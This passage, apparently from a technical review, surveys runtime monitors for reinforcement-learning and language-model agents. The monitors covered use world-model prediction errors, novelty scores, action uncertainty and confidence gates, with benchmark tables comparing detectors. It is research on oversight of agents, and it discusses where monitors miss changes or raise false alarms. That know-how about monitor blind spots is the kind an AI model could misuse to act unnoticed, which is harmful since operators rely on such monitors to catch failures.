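Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is which of eight positions a car occupies, and the screen shows the position clearly. With no history and no image, each position has a probability of 1/8, so the right side is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the history gave the correct position a probability of 90%, the left side is 0.15 bits and the detector does not fire. If the cars suddenly freeze and the history gave the actual position a probability of only 1%, the left side is 6.64 bits and the detector fires.

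A strange-looking image can also trigger the detector by making the right side negative. If the car's position has a probability of only 1/32 given the image without any history, the right side becomes 3 − 5 = −2 bits. The left side can't be negative, so the detector fires.

The history doesn't help to predict the roll of a fair die, so both sides of the inequality equal 2.58 bits and it just holds. In principle, the test tolerates randomness that would give a high raw surprisal, but a slightly worse forecast would violate the inequality.

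The inequality is not guaranteed to hold in general. The supporting derivation assumes a perfectly trained model, and Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that KL divergence can violate the inequality even when nothing is new. Early in training, the left side is larger, so every screen counts as novel. The method therefore still has a threshold of sorts, but the world model's training determines it rather than the user.

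### What the detector caught

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with keys and doors, in four Atari games, and on four simulated robots seen through a camera. They then altered each environment in several ways and ran the agents for 300 episodes in each altered version without retraining them.

They compared their detector with RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), which Danesh and Fern introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). RIQN predicts a range of likely values for each feature of the next observation. In this comparison, five such networks made the predictions, and a CUSUM running total for each feature triggered an alarm when errors accumulated. The researchers tuned RIQN's alarm settings for the different environments, whereas the KL detector has no alarm settings to tune.

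The KL detector had a false-positive rate of at most 1% in every unaltered environment. RIQN averaged 27.5% on the robots and 30.8% on Atari, and reached 52% in the grid world. The paper does not specify whether these are percentages of steps or of episodes, which matters because a detector that fires independently on 1% of normal steps would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-step episodes.

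| Change | KL detector: delay (steps) | KL detector: AUROC | RIQN: delay (steps) | RIQN: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: movement actions reversed | ≤0.01 | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| Freeway: cars invisible | ≤0.01 | ≥0.99 | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Freeway: cars frozen | ≤0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Kangaroo: player moved to another floor | 9.9 | 0.79 | 166 | 0.54 |
| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 46 | 0.95 | 157 | 0.39 |
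| Boxing: one arm disabled | 53 | 0.71 | 348 | 0.51 |
| Walking robot: weak image noise | 18 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Four-legged robot: joints more damped | 113 | 0.51 | 103 | 0.49 |

The KL detector caught seven of the 12 Atari changes almost immediately and two more within about one step. It did badly on the four-legged robot with extra joint damping, which makes the joints resist movement. Raw surprise was no better than guessing there at either of the two damping levels, and RIQN did no better. (The AUROC figures for the KL detector score only the left side of the inequality, so they measure raw surprise and not the complete test.)

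The KL detector can catch changes in behaviour as well as appearance. It detected frozen cars and reversed actions immediately. In the cases it was slow to detect, each step probably still looks almost normal. The detector scores each step separately and keeps no running total, so small deviations don't add up. A running total isn't enough by itself, since RIQN has one and was even slower to detect the gravity change.

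RIQN detected changes faster on some robots. When the pole-balancing robot's pole was slightly heavier, RIQN fired after 6 steps on average, compared with 52 for the KL detector. However, its false-positive rate on that robot was as high as 68%, and a detector that fires most of the time will have a short delay.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried the test on a transformer world model, the type of network that language models use. On Freeway, average detection delays rose to between 2.8 and 13.4 steps, while false positives stayed at or below 1%. The researchers had to improvise each term in the inequality for this model, so the slower detection may come from the adaptation rather than the architecture.

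The entropy of the agent's action choices was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, whether or not the detector had flagged a novelty. This matters for choosing a signal because an agent can be decisive even when its world no longer matches its model's predictions.

### Prediction error against disagreement between models

Another kind of detector predicts the robot's measured state directly, without a hidden code. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five networks on normal episodes. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state. The detector draws 200 samples from each network and compares them with the actual next state. Scoring each step by the error of the closest sample worked best, so one accurate sample among the 1,000 is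 enough for a step to count as normal.

The experiments used four simulated robots and, at a random moment in each episode, changed the robot's body mass, the strength or accuracy of its actions, or an outside force. Minor changes altered the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%.

| AUROC | Pole balancer | Half-cheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor changes, prediction error | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
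| Severe changes, prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Severe changes, disagreement between the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Severe changes, nearest recorded step | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Severe changes, RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Missing the minor changes did little harm, because the agents' rewards fell by at most 1%. More importantly, disagreement between the networks, the usual measure of a model's uncertainty, detected changes much less well than prediction error. It is available before the agent acts, but on two of the robots it was close to guessing. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence. If so, overconfidence is again the reason the useful evidence arrives only after the action.

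A simpler method looks up the recorded steps most similar to the current state, action and next state, and uses the distance to them as the score. It matched the world model on the half-cheetah and came close on the pusher. The world model's advantage was largest on the pole balancer, where the agent corrected for the disturbance so well that it stayed in familiar states, and only the link between its actions and their results was unusual.

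RIQN's poor scores should be read with some caution. Danesh and Fern originally tested it on sensor noise and reported average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95, but Haider and colleagues could not reproduce those results. Two later comparisons found RIQN weak, but the people who ran them were proposing a competing method.

Haider and colleagues also ran into the threshold problem that the KL inequality is meant to avoid. They scored thresholds by F1, which combines the share of changed steps caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Setting the threshold at the largest error seen in normal validation runs gave an F1 of 0.92 on the pole balancer but only 0.60 on the half-cheetah. Setting it at the average error gave 0.62 on the pole balancer and 0.83 on the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah's episodes are five times as long, so its normal data contained more extreme peaks, which pushed the maximum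 too high.

### How an average hid a slippery car

Developers normally discard a world model after training. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025), Domberg and Schildbach proposed keeping it running as a safety check. They then built a system that retrains itself after an alarm, described in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026). The system uses DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, to predict 15 steps ahead, and averages the prediction error over those steps and all the measured variables. It does the same for the predicted reward. It raises an alarm when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average.

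In a test on a real one-tenth-scale model car, the prediction error surged as soon as the controller was moved from simulation to the car. The reward dropped soon after, so the error gave at least a little warning. In a later test, socks on the rear wheels made them slip. The reward fell by around 20% as the car sometimes spun out in corners, but the averaged observation error barely changed.

The error for the car's rate of turning had a clear peak, but averaging diluted it with the errors for the other variables, which the model still predicted well. An averaged error can therefore miss a change that affects only one variable, even if that variable is what makes the car crash.

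### Places the agent had never visited

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested whether their detector responds to the novelty itself. They disabled the goal in the grid world, so that reaching it had no effect, and counted only the agent's interactions with this fake goal as novel. The KL detector's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.21 for RIQN.

The detector was mostly flagging the view of a door from its far side. The rules of the grid world had always allowed this view, but the world model had hardly any data on it. During training, the agent had always started on the left, gone through the door and reached a goal on the right, so it never had a reason to turn round and look back. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

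The original alarms were correct if they are meant to tell an operator that the agent is somewhere its training did not cover, but misleading if they are meant to show what has changed in the environment. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not settle whether these alarms should count as false. They also note that the improvement came from preparing for this particular case, which conflicts with their premise that nobody can anticipate the changes.

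The opposite problem arises when a change happens where the agent never goes. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, made the lava in a grid world safe to walk on, which opened a shortcut. The DreamerV2 agent never found it. An agent that has learned to avoid lava gets no evidence that the lava has changed, so its world model makes no prediction errors that would reveal the change. A prediction monitor likewise can't detect a change in a tool that the agent hasn't called yet.

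### Unfamiliar does not mean about to fail

Domberg and Schildbach assume that where the world model predicts badly, the agent will also act badly, because both learned from the same data. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on this assumption. The evidence comes from Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The agents plan by using a world model to search for a series of actions whose predicted result matches an image of the goal.

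The researchers drew starting points and goals from four increasingly unfamiliar sources: expert recordings from the training data, expert recordings the model hadn't seen, recordings of random actions, and recordings of random actions with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds. They ran 256 attempts for each source and compared the prediction errors of successful and failed attempts.

The errors rose from one source to the next, as they should if they measure unfamiliarity. But for both world models, the errors of successful and failed attempts largely overlapped, even under the strongest shift. A monitor could use the error to estimate how unusual the setting was, but would have little basis for deciding which attempts to stop.

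Unfamiliarity still lowered success rates considerably on average. One model, LeWorldModel, succeeded in 94% of attempts on expert recordings and 50.8% on random ones, and its success rate fell to 6% when the background colour also changed. But some unfamiliar features did no harm. The other model, PLDM, succeeded in 52% of attempts with a differently shaped agent and 50.8% without the change.

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. Both rise together in their data, so it is hard to tell which is responsible. Another possibility is that averaging over a whole attempt mixes errors that affect the push with errors that don't, much as it did with the car's socks.

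In Haider and colleagues' pole-balancing task, severe disturbances reduced the agent's reward by only 2%, yet the detector identified them with an AUROC of 0.96. The detector correctly signalled that the physics had changed, but an operator who stopped the robot in response would usually have stopped one that was still performing well.

Novelty detection can still help before a robot acts. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) used it to limit planning with an imperfect world model, which reduced the effect of the model's mistakes in simulated manipulation tasks.

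### Adding the agent's own uncertainty

A monitor meant to predict failure can also check whether the agent seems to have a clear plan. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both the robot's surroundings are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain.

Its novelty score is based on the current camera image and doesn't involve predicting the next observation. The robot's own vision system processes the image, and two networks take the result as input. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to copy its outputs on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs match closely on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones.

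For the action score, FIPER has the robot's policy generate a batch of possible action sequences for the same moment and estimates their entropy. Römer and colleagues use entropy rather than simple variance because variance would be high whenever a robot could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, even if both plans were good. Entropy stays fairly low if the actions form two tight groups and rises if they scatter.

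FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It sets both thresholds using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The researchers tested it on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, and changed the objects or starting positions to cause failures.

| Alarm rule | Threshold type | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
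|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies with time | 92% | 35% |
| Both scores high | Stricter band | 72% | 16% |
| Either score high | Varies with time | 100% | 95% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% |

Of the two rules that caught about the same share of failures, requiring both scores to be high gave fewer false alarms. It caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs, while accepting either high score caught 93% and flagged 57%. However, requiring both raised the alarm later, at 30% of the maximum run length on average instead of 20%.

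A false-alarm rate of 35% on successful runs is still high. FIPER's statistical guarantee limits false alarms only on normal successful runs, and it doesn't cover the time-varying threshold that gave the best overall results. The test also included many runs in altered settings that the robot handled successfully, where a novelty score is prone to false alarms.

Action uncertainty contributed more than novelty on average. Römer and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The novelty score reached 0.67 alone, the action score 0.74 and the combination 0.78. On their version of Push-T, novelty alone scored 0.55 and adding it to the action score brought no improvement, which fits what Maes and colleagues found on the same kind of task. But on chair pushing, each score reached 0.80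 alone and the combination reached 0.96.

How action uncertainty is measured also matters. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. They then measured how much the robot's actions varied when they shifted the image slightly. This variation predicted imminent failure with an AUROC of 0.496, about chance level.

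A simple classifier that used the controller's internal activations did far better, identifying the last 15 steps before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. But its training runs had the same tasks and starting positions as the test runs. When camera jitter replaced the black rectangle, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

The same classifier also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode with a clean image, at a threshold meant to avoid warnings on 95% of clean steps. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 ordinary clean episodes. But a person supervising the robot would still be interrupted several times per task, despite the near-perfect AUROC.

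### From screens to tool returns

The KL test has a simple counterpart for text. Once a tool return has arrived, its content is known, so each KL divergence reduces to a surprisal. The inequality would then fail, and raise an alarm, if the return were more surprising given the conversation and the action than without any context. Both surprisals cover the same words, so length alone would not trigger the alarm.

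Zollicoffer and colleagues did not try this on text, where it would probably be too lenient. If an order lookup returns a well-formed record for the wrong customer, the conversation still makes an order record much more likely than arbitrary text, which would easily outweigh the surprise at one wrong name. The example of the car's socks suggests scoring each part of a result separately and looking at the worst score, though more scores also mean more chances for a false alarm.

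The fake-goal test carries over more directly. If an agent has only looked up valid order numbers, its runs include no example of the lookup tool's reply to an invalid one, and a world model trained on those runs may flag that ordinary reply as a sign of change. Developers can reduce these false alarms by calling the tools in unusual but legitimate ways before deployment and adding the results to the training data. This is easier with a lookup tool than with one that issues refunds.

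A monitor for language-model agents has far fewer steps in which to detect a change than one for game agents. Delays of around 50 steps may be acceptable in an Atari game, but the place-lookup tasks that Lv and colleagues gave their agents needed at most six tool calls. A text monitor would often have to raise an alarm on the first or second odd return, with little evidence to go on. Game agents also see the same environment repeatedly, and Zollicoffer and colleagues trained RIQN on a million normal steps. Few companies will have that many recorded calls to one tool, so a text monitor has to rely on what a language model learned elsewhere. That makes "normal" harder to define, because a return can resemble many things in the model's training data and still be wrong for this tool.

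FIPER's combination can also be used with text. A monitor could sample several next tool calls and check whether they agree, treating differently worded calls with the same effect as the same call. The uncertainty measures that Oh and colleagues tested were weak predictors of task success, which isn't encouraging, but none of them measured disagreement between complete actions, as FIPER does.

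## Language models that predict what a tool will return

A wrong prediction can only mark an unfamiliar environment if the predictor is usually right in familiar ones. For tool outputs, the best evidence on this comes from a system built to save time. *OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal and spend nearly half their time waiting for the results. While a command runs, a small world model with 0.6 billion parameters predicts its output, and the agent uses the prediction to start on its next command. When the real output arrives, the agent keeps that work if the prediction matches exactly and starts again if it doesn't.

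A prediction takes 0.10 seconds on average and a command takes 1.69, so the agents finished 9% to 14% sooner. A surprise monitor would add little overhead, because a system like this already makes the comparison the monitor needs.

### How often predictions fail when nothing is wrong

Of the world model's 47,762 attempted predictions, 66.4% matched the output exactly, 30.5% were wrong and 3.1% arrived too late to use. Among the predictions that arrived in time, 31.5% were wrong. The tasks were of the kind the model had trained on. A run averages about 12 commands, so if errors were independent, only about 1% of normal runs would have no wrong predictions, and a monitor that fired at every wrong prediction would interrupt nearly every normal run.

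The average also hides large differences between commands. The last column below gives the surprisal of the event that a prediction is wrong, based on how often that happens for each command.

| Command | Exact match (% of attempts) | Wrong (% of predictions in time) | Surprisal of a wrong prediction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| echo (prints text) | 98.4 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| mkdir (creates a folder) | 96.7 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
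| cat (prints a file) | 80.0 | 17.3 | 2.5 |
| python3 (runs a program) | 48.5 | 48.4 | 1.0 |
| ls (lists a folder) | 39.4 | 60.2 | 0.7 |
| date (prints the time) | 0.2 | 99.8 | <0.01 |

Creating a folder normally returns nothing, so any output is worth checking. When a tool returns the current time, a wrong prediction is not a warning sign, and a correct one would be unusual, at 8.7 bits of surprise. A monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each tool.

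Setting a separate threshold for each tool would still be too coarse, because the threshold would also have to depend on whether the contents are already in the agent's history. Montgomery and colleagues attribute the high match rate for file reading to the agent often having created or opened the file earlier in the run. Suppose the world model correctly predicts 95% of files it has seen and 20% of those it hasn't. If 80% of reads are of files it has seen, its overall accuracy is 80%. If a new task sends the agent through a folder where half the files are new to it, accuracy drops to 57.5%, although the command works exactly as before.

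A larger model helps less than one might expect. An 8-billion-parameter world model was still wrong in 25% of the predictions that arrived in time. Taking eight predictions instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right only from 66.4% to 69.0%, and on average only about three of the eight were distinct. Haider and colleagues got their best results on simulated robots by accepting the closest of many samples, but here the extra samples seldom included the right answer when the first guess was wrong.

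### What counts as a correct prediction

Exact matching makes sense when an agent must not continue from the wrong text. A monitor can be more lenient, and Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed fairly detailed rules for lenient matching in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. They trained language models to predict what happens in seven kinds of environment: tool servers, web search, terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The models receive screens as text descriptions.

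The benchmark contains 2,170 steps from real agent runs. At each step, the world model predicts what the tool will return, given the history and the action. A second language model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with what the tool actually returned and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and completeness without padding. The score is the average of the five ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

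The rules for a match depend on the type of content:

- Anything that follows from the history and the action, such as the text of a file the agent just wrote, must match exactly.
- Anything that was in the environment before the agent arrived, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible.
- Process numbers, timestamps and the like only need the right format and a sensible range.

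A monitor with these rules would no longer give a warning over the time of day. But it would also accept any plausible guess about what was already in the environment, even though those contents may be what is unfamiliar.

The larger of the two trained models had the best overall score, 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software projects and 68.2 on tool servers, but only 37.8 on web search, which was still the highest search score of any model tested. These scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions. Three judge models all rated the predictions highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual accuracy, so the models are better at predicting the kind of answer a tool will return than its specific content.

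Zuo and colleagues also needed to pick out the tool returns worth learning from, and their method could help set thresholds. For each call, they measured how many of the return's words were not in the action. The score is low for a tool that repeats its input and high for one that opens a document. A monitor could compare each return with the whole history instead, and group calls by how much new information they return, so nobody would have to classify the tools by hand.

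World-model training also improved the predictions an agent made while working. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict environment responses, then ran it as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks. When its reasoning contained an explicit prediction, they checked whether the real response matched it in meaning. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. The two versions took different actions and chose when to predict, so the steps are not quite comparable.

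Models mispredict some returns even with full knowledge of the tool. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier models a tool's source code, the current data and the call, and asked for the exact return and every change to the data. When the call didn't change the data, the models predicted the return correctly in 66% to 84% of cases. Some misses were trivial, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of returns that were error messages because it wrote the message without the structure around it.

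When a call made three to six changes to the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the tool's return correctly 76.5% of the time but the resulting data only 8.5% of the time. With seven or more changes, the figures fell to 26% and 4%. A correct prediction of the return is therefore weak evidence that the world model predicted the action's effects correctly. Many tools return much the same success message whatever they have changed.

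One partial remedy is to predict structured fields as well as text. The model in *MLE-World* predicts three such fields alongside the terminal output, so other software doesn't have to work out from free text whether a program crashed. A monitor could score such a field separately and use any confidence the model attaches to it.

### Known rooms, new layouts and new rooms

Base rates matter less if errors rise sharply in an unfamiliar environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *From Word to World*, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 40,000 recorded runs in ALFWorld, the household simulation. In test games like those in training, the Qwen model predicted the next observation exactly 99.87% of the time, or about one error in 770 steps, so a single error would be informative.

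For changed layouts and new rooms, the researchers measured success over whole games. An agent plays a game inside the world model, which supplies every observation. The researchers then replay the same actions in the real simulator and record how often those actions succeed. The consistency ratio is this success rate divided by the agent's success rate when it plays in the real simulator. A ratio of 1 means the actions chosen in the world model succeeded as often as those chosen in the real simulator.

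| Average over seven agents | Known rooms | Changed layouts | New rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the real simulator (%) | 61.5 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| Success after replay, Qwen world model (%) | 59.2 | 50.6 | 54.6 |
| Consistency ratio, Qwen | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Consistency ratio, Llama | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The world models did almost as well in new rooms as in known ones. The ratio can miss wrong predictions, because they affect it only when they change the outcome. It is also noisy for weak agents. In the new rooms, GPT-4o-mini had both the highest ratio (1.32, with the Qwen model) and the lowest (0.66, with the Llama model), but it solved only 4% of those games to begin with.

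More importantly, the world models received a list of the room's contents before each game, including things the agent couldn't see, such as a dish sponge in a closed cabinet. Li, Wang and colleagues supplied the list because ALFWorld rearranges the objects for every game, so even a person couldn't predict where they would be. The results therefore show that the models could apply rules to new rooms, such as that opening a cabinet reveals what is inside and taking an object removes it, but not that they could predict what a new room contains.

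A monitor for a real agent would not have such a list, and surprise would do little to distinguish new rooms from old ones with or without it. Without the list, the sponge would be a surprise in both known and new kitchens, because the objects move every time. With it, the model would probably predict well in both.

In WebShop, the simulated shop, the world model also learned how the pages work but not which products the shop sells. With GPT-4o as the agent, the consistency ratio was only 0.56, because the world model had to invent the search results. When the researchers started it from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1. In another example, the request was for the identification codes of banks in Japan. The real service returned entries such as AEON Bank with its code, while the world model returned a correctly formatted list of mostly invented banks with codes like 12345678.

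A world model that generalises well will register little surprise in a new place that follows familiar rules. This is correct when only the rules matter. An agent that can open cabinets in one kitchen can open them in another, so an alarm would be false. When the contents matter, the lack of surprise is a failure. Suppose a shop moves its parcel agent from a practice database to the live one. Every tool responds as before and the model still predicts each call's result well, but a cancelled order now belongs to a real customer. A better world model would not catch this change, though checking the database's name would. Improving the predictor makes it more sensitive to changed rules but less sensitive to new places.

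### Tools that were absent from training

Accuracy does fall when the tool itself is new. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model called MirrorAPI to imitate more than 7,000 online services, using about 95,000 requests and responses. They tested it on services from the training set and on 49 others. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a prediction shares with the real response. GPT-4o, which had no such training, is the control.

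| Test set | MirrorAPI | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Known services, most training data | 74.2 | 10.0 |
| Known services, medium amount | 80.0 | 12.4 |
| Known services, least training data | 86.3 | 14.8 |
| New services, successful calls | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| New services, failed calls | 89.9 | 10.7 |

For successful calls, MirrorAPI scores less than half as high on new services as on known ones. GPT-4o scores about the same on both, so the new services don't seem to be inherently harder. This is the clearest evidence here that prediction errors can mark an unfamiliar tool. But the errors are a crude signal that doesn't measure how familiar a tool is, since among known services, MirrorAPI scored highest on those with the least training data.

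Failed calls reverse the pattern. MirrorAPI predicted the error messages of new services better than the successful responses of known ones. The failures in its training data came from missing or incorrect parameters, and the error messages for those are probably similar across services. An agent that doesn't understand a new tool is likely to call it incorrectly, and the resulting errors would be among the least surprising returns, so a monitor would need to count errors as well as measure surprise.

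Training on one kind of environment can also improve prediction in others. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal predictions alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores also rose on three kinds of environment left out of this training: from 52.0 to 63.5 on software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 on search and from 53.5 to 58.5 on tool servers. They conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may mostly have been learning how to do the prediction task. Either way, a model's predictions won't necessarily be bad in an environment that was absent from its training.

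Poor predictions can improve after only a few examples. Without training on the ALFWorld simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 64.7% of observations exactly, and three examples in its prompt raised this to 77.0%. GPT-5 went from 35.1% to 67.1%. Some of this improvement must come from learning the simulator's wording, since only exact matches count. An agent's own history contains similar examples, so surprise at a new tool may be highest over the first few calls and then fade, even if the agent still uses the tool badly.

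### Errors caused by the agent or by other people

Predictions can also get worse because the agent has changed. Montgomery and colleagues stopped updating one world model after 100 training steps while the agent continued to learn. By step 500, this model matched 57.4% of outputs, compared with 66.5% for one updated throughout. The terminal still worked the same way, but the agent was issuing different commands. A company that upgrades its agent but keeps the old monitor might see a similar gap and wrongly conclude that its tools had changed.

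Weak agents can also make an environment look unpredictable. Li, Wang and colleagues trained their world models on runs by GPT-4o, whose actions were mostly sensible. In a test on SciWorld, the text-based science lab, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when the training data came from four different agents instead of one. Some of the lab's apparent unpredictability therefore came from the agent doing things that GPT-4o wouldn't have done. An alarm in such a case may still be useful, since odd behaviour is worth knowing about, but it gives little information about the environment.

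Other people's actions cause the largest errors of this sort. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the next position in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and carry them out at the same time. The model predicted 65.1% of positions exactly when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% when given one player's. Larger models and longer histories did little to close the gap, because the model still lacked the other players' orders.

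What the model learned about the rules carried over well to two-player games, which were absent from its training. Given everyone's orders, it still clearly beat a simple forecast that every order succeeds. So, depending on whose orders it was given, the model could predict reasonably well in an unfamiliar two-player game but very poorly in a familiar seven-player one.

Most office software has several users. If a colleague edits a customer's record between two of the agent's lookups, the second result will contradict a reasonable prediction, even though the tool is familiar.

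## How well a model's confidence tracks whether its predictions come true

The world model's confidence in a prediction is available before the agent acts, so the agent could, for example, hold back a refund when the model is unsure what the refund call will do. This works only if low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong. Confidence can warn of an unfamiliar environment only if it also falls when the agent enters one.

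### Running only the doubtful programs

*MLE-World* tests such a rule most directly. Its agents write programs that train machine-learning models for Kaggle competitions, and they spend most of their time running candidate programs. A 4-billion-parameter world model reads the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, and predicts what the terminal will print.

The first token of each prediction is one of 82 outcome classes, such as "no exception", ValueError or ImportError. The researchers rescale the probabilities of these 82 tokens so that they add up to 1, and take the largest as the confidence score. If the model gives 70% to "no exception", 20% to ValueError and 10% to all the other classes combined, it predicts "no exception" with a confidence of 0.70. The score doesn't require running the model again, because the model already computes these probabilities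 when it makes the prediction.

If the score is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it treats the predicted output as the result. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and either 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on how the agent searches. Regardless of the threshold, the agent never runs a program that the model expects to time out, and it always runs one whose predicted score would be a new best.

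The researchers tested the model on 1,700 programs it hadn't seen, 100 from each of 17 tasks. It predicted 77.9% of the terminal outputs correctly, compared with 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the better of two general models prompted to do the same job. A prediction counted as correct if it indicated the same repair as the real output or, for a successful run, reported a similar score.

They then sorted the programs into five equal groups by confidence. Accuracy on the outcome class, the terminal output and the validation score rose steadily from the least to the most confident group. The confidence score therefore helps identify doubtful predictions, but it measures only confidence in the class. The model can be almost certain of a KeyError and still name the wrong missing column, which helps explain why it got 86.4% of the classes right but fewer of the outputs.

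The next table shows the gate's results in 12-hour trials. Quality is the percentage of human leaderboard entries that the agent's final program beat.

| How the agent uses predictions | Quality without gate | Quality with gate | Hours of real runs without gate | Hours with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Compares programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
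| Merges four programs into one | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Picks the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Picks the best score plus a bonus for doubt | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| No world model | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |

The gate cut running time by 30% to 40% while maintaining quality, with most differences in quality within the noise. In a separate eight-hour test, a gate that decided at random whether to run each program reached the same quality but needed 5.5 hours of real runs, compared with 4.5 for the confidence gate. The confidence score therefore helped choose which runs to skip.

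The confidence threshold probably contributed less than the table suggests. On the held-out programs, a threshold of 0.50 saved 99.6% of the time it would have taken to run the predicted successes. The new-best rule presumably accounts for nearly all the predicted successes that did run. Of those that were skipped, 17.8% had a predicted score that was off by more than 5%. A search can tolerate such errors because the agent checks its best program before submitting it, but an agent that pays out refunds has no similar check afterward.

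### Tasks the world model had never seen

All 17 tasks also appeared in the model's training data, so the main test covers new programs in familiar environments. An appendix to *MLE-World* adds 300 programs from three tasks that the researchers left out of training.

| Correct predictions (%) | Familiar tasks, world model | Familiar tasks, DeepSeek | New tasks, world model | New tasks, DeepSeek |
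|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 42.1 |
| Outcome class | 86.4 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 63.7 |
| Validation score within 5% | 78.1 | 18.6 | 44.7 | 21.3 |

The world model's accuracy fell by about 25 points or more on every measure, while DeepSeek's rose slightly, so the new tasks don't seem to be harder in themselves. A warning would be useful here, but to give one, the confidence score would have to fall by roughly as much as outcome-class accuracy, about 26 points. The appendix doesn't report confidence on these tasks, though it is the result that matters most here and would be easy to check. Without it, we can't tell whether the gate would have run more programs or trusted more wrong predictions.

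### Ranking, calibration and shift

Accuracy that rises with confidence is a weaker property than calibration. A model could be right 40% of the time at a stated 60%, 55% at a stated 80% and 70% at a stated 99%. Its confidence would rank the predictions correctly but be much too high throughout. This matters when setting thresholds. To keep errors at about 15%, the gate in *MLE-World* needed a threshold of 0.90 for predicted successes but only 0.83 for predicted failures. The two error rates use different criteria, but neither threshold could have been chosen from the confidence scale alone, without comparing predictions with real runs.

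Calibration alone isn't enough either. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that a model that always states the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish one case from another. A gate needs confidence that varies with the risk and a threshold checked against outcomes.

Measurements of calibration and ranking apply only to the kind of cases they were made on, so neither property is guaranteed to hold in a new environment.

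### Where calibration comes from

There is still good reason to expect some calibration from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by asking a model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. Base models were well calibrated on this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. The models tested had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters.

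Their explanation is that miscalibration leaves an easy improvement on the table. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite of two answers but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. Its average surprisal is

−0.6 log2(0.7) − 0.4 log2(0.3) = 1.004 bits

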